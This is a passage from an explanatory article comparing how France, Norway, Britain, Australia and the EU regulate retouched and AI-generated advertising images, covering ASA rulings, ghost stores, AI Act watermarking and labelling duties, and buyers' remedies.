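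Norway also had a legal reason to stress health. Through the EEA, it is bound by the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which largely stops countries from adding their own rules to protect consumers' economic interests but leaves them free to make rules for other purposes, such as health. The directive lists 31 practices that are always unfair. Retouching is not among them, so a regulator can find a retouched advertisement unfair only after examining its circumstances.

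The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Norway follows EEA law, raised this problem in March 2020. It could not easily tell from the proposal whether the label was meant to protect consumers' economic interests. If so, the directive would apply, even though Norway wanted to strengthen consumer protection. The Norwegian government answered that the purpose was to improve health, and that any effect on what people bought was secondary. But elsewhere in the bill, it cited consumer protection as well as public health to justify the label under the separate rules on free movement of services.

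By this argument, a country bound by the directive would have trouble extending such a label to retouched goods. A rule that every recoloured dress must carry a notice would be meant to protect people's buying decisions, the area where the directive leaves the least room for national additions. A general label would more likely have to come from the EU, whose own transparency duties are a separate matter.

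### One dress and six changes

Suppose a shop photographs a woman in a cream knitted dress to advertise the dress. The table shows which changes to the picture would require a notice in the shop's own advertising in France or Norway, or in a French influencer's paid post.

| Change to the picture | Shop in France | Influencer in France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software slims the woman's waist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
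| Software removes a pimple from her cheek | No | Arguably | Yes |
| A stylist clips the dress tighter at the back before the photograph | No | No | No |
| Software turns the dress from cream to green | No | No | No |
| An image generator replaces the whole woman | Probably not | Yes | No |
| An image generator adds a new room behind her | No | No | No |

The change of colour matters most to a buyer. If the shop stocks only cream dresses, the green one in the picture doesn't exist, yet neither country's label law requires a notice, so general consumer law has to cover it. In Norway, the same Marketing Control Act bans misleading advertising that is likely to lead consumers to buy something they otherwise would not have bought. It also requires advertisers to have evidence for their factual claims when they advertise. If the shop does sell a green version and the software matched its shade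 correctly, the shop has probably done nothing wrong.

Software that slims a woman's waist also narrows the dress around it, so the picture shows a closer fit and perhaps a different cut. Norway's mark covers only the retouching of the person, and a buyer who discounts the slimmed waist may still expect the knit to cling. A stylist can produce almost exactly the same picture by clipping the dress, with no mark required. In both cases, a buyer who receives a looser dress would have to complain under general consumer law.

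In cosmetics advertising, retouching a model can also misrepresent the product, because the altered part of the body is the evidence that the product works. An advertiser needs the Norwegian mark if it digitally lengthens a model's eyelashes to sell mascara or smooths her skin to sell foundation. The mark warns viewers not to compare themselves with the model, and may lead some of them to doubt the product too. But marking the person as retouched does not make a false demonstration lawful, because the ban on misleading advertising still applies.

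The labels apply only to changes to people's bodies. In either country, the seller of the knitted lampshade could copy good stitches over the dropped one, or generate a picture of a lampshade that doesn't exist, without having to label the image.

### Whether the labels help viewers

Norway's case for the mark assumed that viewers who saw it would realise that the person doesn't really look like that, and would then feel less desire to look the same. Over time, attitudes were expected to change and advertising to add less to the pressure to look a certain way. The government conceded in the bill that it did not know what effect such labels have. Researchers had already tested them in experiments, and a 2020 systematic review and meta-analysis by Danthinne and colleagues found little sign that they protect viewers' body image.

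The Norwegian government relied mainly on evidence that young people felt pressure about their bodies and liked the idea of labelling. For a 2014 report, the consumer research institute SIFO interviewed 26 people and surveyed 242 pupils at two upper secondary schools. Of the pupils, 85 per cent of the girls and 30 per cent of the boys said they felt pressure about their bodies, and most thought labelling was a good idea. In a 2018 survey of nearly 2,000 young people by Press, the youth organisation of Save the Children Norway, 43 per cent reported such pressure every day. These findings explain why politicians wanted to act, but they are not evidence that labelling pictures would make anyone feel better.

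Another SIFO study, from 2019, gives some reason to doubt that labels help. The participants, aged 15 to 20, already knew that advertisers, celebrities and influencers retouch their pictures. They criticised the ideals in those pictures but admitted that the ideals influenced them. They found it hard to stay critical when they used social media almost automatically every day. If that knowledge did not protect them, a reminder may not help much either. A supporter of the law could reply that general knowledge is easy to forget while scrolling, whereas the mark appears on the harmful picture itself. The participants also supported labelling.

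Some of the bodies the government consulted worried about how viewers would interpret the mark. The Media Authority wanted it to state that the person in the picture was retouched, so that nobody would think it referred to the background. A group of teenagers advising the Ombudsman for Children were concerned about calling a picture "fake", because the word would also label the body of the person shown. The government recognised that people might stop noticing a mark they saw everywhere. It gave this as a reason to exempt harmless edits such as red-eye removal, although the final rule required a mark even for retouching a single pimple.

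### Whether they deter retouching

Even if the label had no effect on viewers, it could still discourage advertisers from retouching. The Norwegian government gave this argument considerable weight and had an example in Oslo. In March 2018 the city council banned the use of the city's own advertising space for ads that add to pressure about bodies. The city allowed retouched pictures only with a clear label and wrote this into its contracts for advertising on bus shelters, city bikes and the metro. Oslo later told the government that advertisers had responded by not using retouched pictures there, so few labels appeared. Bærum, Trondheim, Stavanger and several other municipalities introduced similar bans.

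Oslo's success may not carry over to the whole country, though. The city owned the advertising space and could refuse to renew the contract of a company that broke the rule. Its label was also much harsher than the national one. It warned that retouched advertising is harmful to health and can lead to poor self-esteem and eating disorders, and few brands would want that next to their name. A lack of labels could mean either that advertisers had stopped retouching or that they had carried on without saying so, and only the original files could show which.

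When the Norwegian bill appeared in 2021, there was only scattered evidence of the French label's effects. One picture agency had stopped using retouched images. Some leading model agencies had begun to avoid very thin models, but a separate French rule requiring models to have a medical certificate could explain that just as well. The Norwegian government thought it was too early to judge.

The label can also lead advertisers to get the same picture in other ways. The Ombudsman for Children feared that advertisers would choose models who already fitted the ideal, and that models would have surgery to keep their work. The government agreed that the rule could increase dieting among models and the use of fillers and botox, but did not think this should stop the law. It thought a label for bodies changed by surgery or dieting would be impossible to enforce. It also had little faith in self-regulation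 by the industry. An advisory group set up by Australia's government in 2009 had proposed voluntary guidelines, which the group's head later called a failure.

### Compliance and enforcement in Norway

Seven months after the Norwegian law took effect, CORQ's *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged* found that very little seemed to have changed, especially among influencers. The Consumer Authority had received complaints and was investigating, but had fined nobody. CORQ suggested that influencers had a commercial reason not to label their edits, because admitting that they had smoothed their skin in a foundation advertisement could damage their credibility.

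That spring the authority (Forbrukertilsynet, 2023) wrote to a clinic about its marketing on TikTok. It explained the duty to mark retouched bodies, along with the rules on marketing to children and on identifying advertisements in social media. It also reminded the clinic that the advertiser bears the main responsibility.

The trade news site Kom24 reported that the authorities had carried out only two inspections in a little over three years and had punished nobody. The Consumer Authority maintained that the rules had a preventive effect. That is possible, since some advertisers obey a law without enforcement, but two inspections are too few to show how many do. Advertisers who retouch a body and leave off the label have had little reason to expect to be punished. Kom24 also reported on a survey in which children, young people and marketers were all sceptical of the label, though for different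 reasons.

A larger gap in Norway's law concerns people generated with AI. According to Kom24, the Consumer Authority says that the labelling duty does not cover them, although it considers the use of AI in advertising potentially problematic. This fits the wording of the law, which concerns changes that make a person's body deviate from reality, since a generated person has no real body. A shop that would have to label a photograph after slimming the model's waist can therefore generate a thinner woman without a label. In 2021 the government worried that advertisers would avoid the label by hiring thinner models. Generating one is cheaper, and the image may be further from any real body than the retouched photograph it replaces. Norway's political parties disagree fundamentally about whether advertisers should have to label AI advertising.

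## British rulings on retouched and generated advertisements

Britain has no general rule that advertisers must disclose retouching or the use of AI. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the UK, considers whether a picture makes the product look better than it is. Smoothing a model's cheek is therefore most likely to count as misleading if the product is supposed to smooth cheeks, whereas Norway requires advertisers to mark such an edit whatever they are selling.

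The ASA is independent of the government and works with the cooperation of advertisers, agencies and media owners, according to a press release on the website of the Chartered Trading Standards Institute (2018). Trade associations for those three groups make up the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the code that the ASA applies outside broadcasting. Three of its rules matter most for product images:

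- Rule 3.1 forbids marketing that materially misleads people or is likely to.
- Rule 3.7 requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence, before they publish, for claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective and that can be proved.
- Rule 3.11 forbids misleading consumers by exaggerating what a product can do.

Under CAP's *Misleading advertising*, the ASA generally asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. Under rule 3.7, the ASA may treat a claim as misleading if the advertiser has no adequate evidence for it, so a complainant does not have to prove that the goods differ from the picture.

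When the ASA upholds a complaint, it normally tells the advertiser not to run the advertisement again in the same form. Outside broadcasting, it cannot fine advertisers. It can name the advertiser on its website, buy search advertisements that publicise the breach, and ask search engines and social media companies to remove the advertiser's advertisements. CAP can ask media owners to refuse the advertiser space. As a last resort, the ASA refers a case to Trading Standards, the public service that enforces consumer law. The ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* explains that Trading Standards decides for itself whether to act. A government answer on Parallel Parliament mentions prosecution as one option. The ASA says it rarely needs to refer a case, because most advertisers follow its rulings to protect their reputations.

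### Retouched skin in foundation advertisements

In 2011 Jo Swinson, a member of parliament, complained about two magazine advertisements for foundation made by L'Oréal brands. She believed that software, not the make-up, had produced the look of the skin in the pictures.

The Lancôme advertisement showed the actress Julia Roberts and promised a complexion that was "beautifully flawless". L'Oréal attributed her appearance in the picture to her naturally good skin and the flattering light used by the photographer Mario Testino. It supplied red-carpet photographs as evidence of her skin, and laboratory pictures of testers before and after using the product. It also listed the retouching techniques but maintained that they had not changed anything directly relevant to the foundation's performance. The ASA accepted that the foundation could improve skin, but it could not conclude that the picture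 was accurate because L'Oréal had not shown what difference the retouching made to the final image.

L'Oréal's ad for the Maybelline foundation "The Eraser" showed the face of the model Christy Turlington divided into blocks with and without the product, with small print reading "Illustrated effect". L'Oréal admitted that it had lightened the skin and reduced the shadows around the eyes, but pointed out that fine lines were still visible where the foundation had been applied. The ASA agreed about the lines and found the written claims broadly consistent with consumer tests. But the area around the model's left eye had been retouched, and the text emphasized dark circles and crow's feet. L'Oréal could not show that buyers could expect the difference seen between the blocks.

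The ASA upheld both complaints because the advertisers "could not demonstrate" that the images were accurate, according to a statement quoted by Goldberg (2011) in *Guidance on the Use of Digital Enhancements Re-Issued*. It did not find that either foundation worked less well than the picture suggested. Comparing the published pictures with unretouched files might have shown whether they were accurate.

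### Beauty filters on tanning products

In two 2021 rulings, the ASA applied the same reasoning to beauty filters, which change a person's appearance in a phone's camera or a social media app. The tanning brand Skinny Tan had reposted two Instagram stories by an influencer, Elly Norris, who had used a filter called "Perfect Tan". The company argued that it had not paid her and that she had commented on how the product went on and smelled, not on its colour. The ASA thought viewers would take her darkened face as the result of the tan, which made the filter "directly relevant" to the product's claimed effect. Skinny Tan had made the stories part of its own marketing by reposting them, so a brand cannot avoid the code by using a customer's pictures.

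Another influencer, Cinzia Baylis-Zullo, filmed herself applying Tanologist drops with a filter that smoothed her skin, darkened it slightly and added freckles. The company said she was only demonstrating how to apply the drops and the tan had not yet developed. But she had told viewers she had been using the drops for some time, and the ASA concluded that viewers would attribute her complexion to the product. The filter's name appeared at the top of the screen, and some viewers might have recognised it as a filter, but the ASA did not think this changed the overall impression.

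Under these rulings, an altered picture breaks the code if the alteration affects the advertised quality and the advertiser cannot show that the result is realistic. For example, a tanning company may tidy the bathroom behind the model. By the same test, the seller of the knitted lampshade could brighten the wall but not add a ninth cable to the knitting.

The accuracy of a filtered image is harder to prove than that of a retouched one. In *The (mis)use of social media beauty filters when advertising cosmetic products*, the ASA points out that people usually apply a filter while taking the picture, so there is unlikely to be a "before" version to compare. It accepts that a company could design a filter that accurately reproduced its product's effect, but the company would need evidence that it did.

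The ASA is stricter about pictures that advertisers present as a record of results. A Facebook video for Oneade, a skincare brand, showed a green tea mask stick apparently wiping away blemishes and acne, followed by a before-and-after picture. Oneade did not reply to the ASA, which upheld the complaint. In *Don't gloss over the facts*, the ASA uses the case to remind advertisers that they must use genuine before-and-after photographs and hold signed and dated proof that the photographs are genuine. A generated pair could not meet that requirement even if the product worked exactly as shown, so the British position is close to the American rule on simulated proof.

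### The robot puppy

In January 2026 a company trading as WiggyDog advertised a toy robot puppy on Meta's platforms. According to the ASA's ruling, the video showed a brown puppy climbing out of a toy box, walking, sitting, wagging its tail and licking someone's hand. A white puppy also moved around and wagged its tail, and in another scene someone held both puppies while they turned their heads.

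The voice-over came from a supposed grandmother who had bought the toy, "Wuffy", for her granddaughter Emma. She said it recognised Emma's voice, sat on command, barked when spoken to and wagged its tail "exactly like a real puppy". She also said it had "completely fooled" a neighbour who was a vet, and that three neighbours had asked where the family adopted it.

Twenty-two people complained that the advertisement exaggerated how the toy looked and what it could do. UAB CommerceCore, the company behind WiggyDog, replied that it had withdrawn the advertisement after an internal review and did not intend to use it again. It said it was also reviewing its compliance procedures, but it sent no evidence about the toy.

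The ASA upheld the complaints on 25 March 2026. It reasoned that consumers would understand from both the voice-over and the footage that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog. Advertisers need evidence for such a claim, and WiggyDog had none, so the advertisement exaggerated the product and broke rules 3.1, 3.7 and 3.11. The ASA ordered the company not to run it again in that form, and not to exaggerate its products' appearance or functions in future, in words or images.

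The ASA did not decide how WiggyDog had made the video, writing only that the puppies appeared to be "real and/or AI-generated". The outcome did not depend on which, because footage of a real spaniel would have misled buyers about a mechanical toy just as much. The ASA also did not describe the toy itself, so the ruling is evidence that the seller could not support its depiction of the toy, but it is little evidence of what buyers received.

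STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled* describes an ITV News investigation that found generated pictures and videos promoting the toy as "Wuffy", "Wiggy" or "Waggy". ITV also found that people who ordered various products advertised in AI videos had received items that looked very different. In the United States, the consumer group TINA.org issued an alert, *Wuffy and Other ‘AI’ Dogs*, about a YouTube advertisement with nearly the same script. A grandfather narrated it, but it still featured a neighbour who was a vet and a granddaughter called Emma.

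### A bootmaker called Henry

The ASA had already dealt with generated images in a case about the seller's story. In November 2024, a Facebook advertisement and a website for Henry's Boots described a cobbler who had made boots by hand for more than 30 years, sometimes working 80 hours a week, and was now closing his workshop. The advertisement included a fake newspaper page headed "Henry's final farewell", pictures of a man making shoes, and an offer of up to 80 per cent off. The website promised a lifetime guarantee and no-questions-asked refunds.

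The ASA raised the case itself. It challenged the claims that Henry made the boots, that the business was closing and that the guarantee existed, along with the missing business address. The code treats an address as material information when an advertisement quotes prices, but the website's terms listed "Company details: on request". The ASA received no reply, and on 9 April 2025 it upheld all four points because it had seen no evidence for the three claims and the address was missing.

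The AI images played a limited part in the ruling. The ASA opened the case on the understanding that the pictures of the man were AI-generated and that Henry was not a real person. In its assessment, it said only that the pictures appeared to be AI-generated, and it counted them with the text among the things that would lead consumers to believe that Henry and his workshop were real. It did not treat the use of AI as a breach, and it made no finding that pictures of the boots were generated or inaccurate. Photographs of a hired actor at a workbench would probably have led to the same ruling.

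Still, the pictures of Henry implied that the boots were handmade. A photograph of a boot can't show who stitched it, so a buyer who wants handmade goods has to rely on what the seller says about the maker. A seller can generate a picture of a fictitious maker as easily as one of a product, and put it beside an accurate picture of a factory-made boot.

### The same rules for cameras and generators

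The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes*, published in 2026, sets out its general position that the code applies however an advertiser made the content. The ASA's earlier advice, *Generative AI & Advertising*, explains that this is because the ASA judges an advertisement by how consumers will interpret it, regardless of the tool used. The advice allows that the method may matter in some cases, such as when generated images overstate how well a product works.

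In a 2026 case, the ASA upheld a complaint from the BBC's *Watchdog* programme about the hair-styling company Airbrush UK, which had advertised its tool with videos of women using a different one. These were apparently ordinary influencer videos, and the ASA could see the brand name "Beauty Works" on the product in two of them.

The ASA is doubtful about labels on generated images. Its *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* (2025) suggests that advertisers first ask whether people would be misled without a disclosure, and then whether the disclosure would clarify the advertisement or contradict it. Disclosing that an influencer is AI-generated may correct a false impression, but labelling a generated picture of a face cream's results would not if the cream cannot produce them. This follows from rule 3.9, which lets a qualification clarify a claim but not contradict it. In *AI robotic dog ad ruled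 misleading*, the law firm Wiggin applied the point to the robot puppy and concluded that a label would not have stopped the advertisement from misleading people.

Under this approach, a seller may use a generated product image without a notice if the image matches the goods and the seller can prove it. This is close to the test Justice Harlan proposed in the American shaving cream case, except that in Britain the advertiser has to produce the evidence. It does not help buyers who want to know that a picture is generated even when it is accurate. Two industry bodies went a little further in 2023, with a principle that advertisers should be open about AI where it features prominently and consumers are unlikely to notice it.

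Advertisers are also responsible for the advertisements their software produces. GALA's *ASA Warns On AI-generated Content And Deepfakes* (2026) describes how the clothing company Stripe & Stare used Google's automated tools to produce an advertisement for pyjamas. The ASA held the company primarily responsible for it. A seller who lets a listing tool redraw a lampshade would therefore have to check that the image still shows the cables correctly.

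### Shops that do not answer

Rule 3.7 makes it easy to win a case against a seller who provides no evidence. On the same day as the robot puppy ruling, the ASA ruled against Charmfay Shop, which had advertised a thick, knitted "Viking" hoodie. A buyer complained that the garment was not knitwear and looked nothing like the picture. Osborne Clarke (2026) noted that the ASA did not need to examine the garment because Charmfay had failed to provide any evidence.

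The ASA referred both Henry's Boots and Airbrush UK to CAP's compliance team. CAP's *Non-broadcast compliance procedures* describes how the team works. It looks for a named contact on the seller's website and in the company register, and may ask a social media platform to forward its messages. After an ASA investigation, the team typically gives the advertiser 24 hours to comply. It can then ask platforms to take the advertisement down, and Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and others have volunteered to act swiftly on such requests. If an advertisement is clearly fraudulent, the team may go to the platform first.

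These steps remove advertisements, but they do not return buyers' money or prevent the seller from opening another shop. Naming a company online works if the company needs to keep its name, but a shopper who looks up a newly invented boutique will not find a warning about the bootmaker its owners previously traded as. The process can also take longer than a closing-down sale. Nearly five months passed between the ASA seeing Henry's advertisement and publishing its ruling.

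The ASA may do better by searching for advertisements itself than by waiting for complaints about sellers. Its Active Ad Monitoring system uses AI to find online advertisements that might break the rules, and staff review the results. The ASA estimates that the system processed about three million advertisements in 2023. It flagged one for Ashlen, an online shop that claimed to be closing its range of sword-shaped hair pins. The ruling on that advertisement was one of a group on false closing sales in October 2024. Such a system could recognise the same story under a new shop name, though the ASA would still depend on platforms to remove the advertisement.

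### Australia's warnings about ghost stores

Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), has dealt with many shops like Henry's, which it calls ghost stores. These online sellers pose as local boutiques, often with a sad story about closing down, and send cheap goods from overseas. In *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses*, the ACCC estimated that it had received at least 360 reports about 60 retailers since the start of 2025. The warning signs it listed include AI-generated images of the owners or staff, which can sometimes be identified by the picture's web address, and product photographs taken from sites that sell the same item for much less.

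On 3 July 2025 the ACCC issued public warning notices about four such websites, including Everly Melbourne and Double Bay Boutique. It alleged that none was based where it claimed, that none was about to close, and that the clothes and shoes were of lower quality than advertised. The ACCC can issue a notice when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of consumer law, someone has been or is likely to be harmed, and a warning is in the public interest. It can act before anyone has traced the owner or won a case, but a notice protects only shoppers who see it, and only while the shop keeps its name. The ACCC knew that ghost stores tend to close and reopen under the name of another suburb or city.

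The regulator also wrote to Meta, where the shops advertised, and to Shopify, whose software many of them appeared to use, asking both to scrutinise the operators. SBS's *Misleading 'ghost stores' trick Australian consumers* suggests that governments could try to block the advertising, since they cannot give shoppers an effective legal claim against a business overseas. In New Zealand, Consumer NZ reported on a buyer who lost $190 on two unwearable dresses, and the Commerce Commission has received reports about several bogus boutiques.

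Intermediaries can do more for buyers than a warning can. In June 2026, according to the law firm Mallesons, the ACCC asked Amazon, eBay, Kogan and Fruugo to remove listings for banned toys containing small, powerful magnets. All four agreed to remove the listings, contact customers and offer refunds. However, a banned magnet is easier to identify than a dress that falls short of its picture. And when a ghost store sells through its own website, there is no marketplace to remove the listing or offer a refund.

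## What EU law asks of image generators, sellers and marketplaces

Since August 2026, businesses in the European Union have had to label some generated product images as artificial, which Britain generally doesn't require. The duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It can apply to pictures of objects, unlike the French and Norwegian rules on retouching labels. Older EU consumer law still applies when a picture doesn't match the goods.

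The AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses such a system for professional purposes. The maker of an image generator is a provider, and a furniture shop that generates its own pictures is a deployer. A marketplace that only displays other people's pictures is neither, and its main duties come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

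### The generator's hidden mark

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark generated or manipulated pictures in a format that software can read, and must make them detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that people must also be able to get a tool that detects the mark. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people use their output in the EU, unless they could not have foreseen that it would end up there.

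Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act a few weeks earlier, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Sellers got no extra time for their own labels. Nobody has to mark or label a picture generated before 2 August, so a shop can apparently keep using an unlabelled picture it generated in July.

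The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help companies comply. Providers who sign it must normally mark images with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone.

Metadata is information stored in the image file alongside the pixels. When a seller generates a picture of a sofa, the generator's software records in the metadata that an AI system made the picture. The software then computes a hash of the picture, a number that would almost certainly change if even one pixel did, and signs the record and the hash with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since.

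The C2PA manifest is a widely used format for such records. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, reads the code as encouraging publishers to use these manifests if they add more details about a picture.

Signed metadata is hard to forge, but it can easily be lost. A screenshot of the sofa picture is a new file without the record, and many websites discard metadata when they shrink an uploaded picture. Once the record is gone, the signature can't be used to show that it existed.

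An invisible watermark is in the pixels themselves. In a simple version, a secret key determines a pattern w, which has a value of +1 or −1 for each pixel. The software adds a faint copy of the pattern to the picture:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the original brightness of the pixels, x′ their brightness after marking, and α the strength of the mark. To check a picture, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies each result by the matching value in the pattern, and averages the products. This average is close to α in a marked picture. In an unmarked one it is close to zero, because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel out.

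Suppose the picture has a million pixels and its brightness has a standard deviation of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. Chance alone would typically produce an average of about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05. A mark with a strength of one brightness step, too faint for most people to notice, would produce an average about twenty times as large.

Cropping or resizing the picture would make this simple detector fail, because the pixels would no longer line up with the pattern. Many newer systems use neural networks trained to embed and find marks that survive such changes. Others hide a pattern in the random noise the generator starts from, and the detector estimates that noise from the finished picture.

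To remove a watermark, someone can add noise to the picture and have a second image generator clean it up. The second generator can rebuild the sofa because it has learned what sofas look like, but nothing it has learned would lead it to rebuild the watermark's faint pattern. A user who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to switch the watermarking off. The code requires signatories' terms of use to forbid removing metadata marks, but a provider of an open-source model only has to alert users to this in its documentation.

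The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is a photograph. A valid mark is much better evidence that an AI system was involved, but it doesn't show whether the sofa's legs are oak. Buyers won't normally see the mark either. The Commission expects those who want to know to use a detection tool, but few are likely to do that for every sofa on a page of search results.

### Edits that need no mark

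Providers don't have to mark a picture if their system only helped with standard editing or did not substantially alter what the user supplied. The Commission lists minor cropping, small colour corrections, sharpening and deleting a background among the exempt edits. It expects a mark if the system inserts, removes or replaces objects in a way that changes the meaning of the picture, or makes extreme changes to its colour.

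These examples suit product images poorly. The Commission's list of exempt edits includes colouring black-and-white pictures. But colouring a black-and-white photograph of a sofa means guessing the colour of the fabric, and a buyer may choose the sofa for that colour. Filling in the dropped stitch on the knitted lampshade is a tiny edit, but it hides a defect.

The general test is whether an edit affects the picture's "meaning, style or intent", and hiding a defect in goods for sale arguably does. An editing tool can't easily detect which small changes matter to a buyer, so its provider may find it simplest to mark everything. Edits made with ordinary software, such as copying neighbouring stitches over the gap by hand, fall outside the AI Act.

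### Three pictures of a sofa

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deep fake is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as a generated or manipulated picture, video or sound recording that closely resembles an existing person, object, place or event, and that someone would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The Commission counts consumer goods as objects. A product image can be a deep fake even if the seller didn't intend to deceive anyone.

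Suppose a shop uses a reference photograph to generate a picture of a sofa it stocks. The picture resembles an existing object, so it is a deep fake if it also falsely appears authentic or truthful. It fairly clearly does if the cushions look plumper than they are. The Commission's example of a deep fake is a generated product picture that can mislead people about the product's actual appearance, including by making it look more appealing than in real life.

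An accurate generated picture is harder to classify. The Commission treats content as authentic if its source or creation process is what it purports to be, and as truthful if it is factually correct. A generated picture that shows every detail of the product correctly is truthful, but it falsely appears authentic if shoppers take it for a photograph. Since the definition says "authentic or truthful", falsely appearing authentic seems to be enough. However, the Commission's product example covers only pictures that can mislead people about the product. A cautious seller would label the accurate picture too.

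Under the Commission's guidelines, a realistic picture of a sofa that the shop will make only if people order it would be a deep fake if shoppers took it for a photograph of a finished one. The Act refers to "existing" objects, but the Commission interprets the word broadly, to include anything that can plausibly exist. That covers an ordinary-looking sofa, but probably not one that floats in the air. The seller could argue that this stretches the word "existing". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

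A picture of a photographed sofa in a generated room usually needs no visible label. The Commission gives a real product, such as a car, shown against a generated background as an example of content that is not a deep fake. But the exemption applies only if the picture is unlikely to mislead people about the product. It may mislead them if the generator makes the room too small, so that a two-seat sofa looks as though it seats three, or if it extends the sofa itself, as some background generators do. Even when no visible label is needed, the generator's provider would probably have to mark the file, because adding a whole room goes beyond standard editing.

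Whether a picture is a deep fake depends partly on what viewers expect, so a seller could argue, as under American law, that shoppers no longer assume product pictures are photographs. The Commission limits this argument by considering everyone likely to see the picture, including children and older people who know less about AI. A picture can therefore be a deep fake even if the average shopper would recognise it as generated.

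### The seller's label

People must be able to see the label without special tools, so a seller cannot rely on the generator's hidden mark. The label must appear when a person first sees the picture. Online, people often first see it as a thumbnail in search results, so a notice further down the product page would come too late. The Commission also rejects notices placed in terms of use or behind layers of menus. Deep fakes in evidently creative or satirical works may carry a less intrusive label, but an ordinary product listing is unlikely to qualify.

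The duty applies to sellers outside the EU if they direct their pictures at people there. It doesn't apply to a private individual selling an old sofa. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people become deployers if they regularly earn money from the activity.

Some businesses may avoid the duty to label a picture because they didn't generate it. A shop that hires an advertising agency and lets it decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a shop that copies a generated picture from a factory's catalogue is not a deployer either. The agency or factory may have a duty to label the picture, but a buyer who sees the unlabelled copy will probably never find out who generated it. In France, by contrast, advertisers must check whether the photographs they buy show a retouched figure.

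Providers and deployers who break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, so a furniture shop with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

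### When the picture misleads

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to product images whatever tool the seller used. Article 6 bans misleading actions. A picture can break this rule if it gives false information, or if its overall presentation deceives the average consumer even though each detail is correct. The deception must concern something such as the product's existence, composition or main characteristics. It must also be likely to change a purchasing decision, much as under the ASA's test.

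Such a decision can come long before payment. In a 2013 case about a supermarket promotion for a laptop that a shopper could not find in stock, the Court of Justice held that the directive also protects the decision to enter the shop. Clicking on a thumbnail of a sofa is probably similar enough to count, in which case the seller can't rely on a correct description that the buyer sees only after clicking.

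Careful sellers can break the rule too. In another 2013 case, an Austrian travel agency had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but let another agency book rooms too. The Court held that the false claim could be a misleading practice even if the agency had not been careless. By the same reasoning, a shop whose listing tool adds a row of buttons to a sofa would have difficulty defending itself by blaming the software.

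Article 7 bans sellers from omitting, hiding or obscuring material information. The directive doesn't name the use of an image generator as material, but it does treat information that EU law requires in commercial communications that way. A regulator could argue that this now includes the deep fake label. The seller could answer that Article 50(4) is a general rule about AI content, not a rule about advertising. If the regulator won this point, it would still have to show that the missing label was likely to affect the decision to buy.

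As in Britain, courts and authorities can require traders to prove their factual claims. The best proof that a generated image of a sofa is accurate would be the actual sofa. If the proof is missing or too weak, courts and authorities can treat the claim as inaccurate.

### What the buyer can claim

Regulators can stop a misleading picture, and buyers who have already received the wrong goods can seek a remedy from the seller under the Sale of Goods Directive of 2019. Goods must match the description in the contract and have the qualities that a buyer can reasonably expect, given public statements by the seller and the manufacturer, particularly in advertising. A product picture can shape both the description and the expectation. The seller is liable for faults that exist on delivery and appear within two years. If a fault appears within at least the first year, the law generally presumes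 that it existed on delivery.

The buyer can first ask for a free repair or replacement. Neither helps much if the picture shows a sofa that doesn't exist, because the seller has no matching sofa to send. In that case the buyer can ask for a price reduction or end the contract for a refund. The seller can prevent the buyer from ending the contract only by proving that the mismatch is minor.

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets online buyers withdraw from most purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they don't need to prove that the picture was false. Since June 2026, sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, but the buyer usually pays to send the goods back, which for a sofa can cost a substantial part of its price. A buyer who can show that the sofa doesn't match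 its picture is therefore better off claiming under the Sale of Goods Directive, because the seller then pays for the return.

Buyers cannot withdraw if the goods are made to their own specifications. In 2020 the Court of Justice applied this exception to a fitted kitchen that the seller had not yet started to make. A person who orders a sofa in a custom width may therefore lose the right to withdraw as soon as the contract exists, before there is a sofa to compare with the picture. A buyer who orders the shop's standard design should keep that right, even if the shop makes the sofa only after receiving the order. In either case the buyer is still entitled to a sofa that matches its description.

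All these rights depend on buying from a trader and being able to find that trader. They are of little use against a shop that has closed and reopened under another name, so the buyer may turn to the marketplace.

### What the marketplace must do

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. Illegal content includes listings that break consumer law. A marketplace has no general duty to monitor what sellers upload, so it doesn't have to compare every picture with the goods.

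A buyer can give a marketplace the necessary knowledge by sending a notice that is precise enough for a diligent company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A photograph of a flat acrylic disc beside a listing that shows a solid ornament might well be enough. It is harder to prove that a sofa's fabric looks cheaper than it does in the listing, because the marketplace has only the buyer's photograph and the seller's word, and has probably never handled the sofa.

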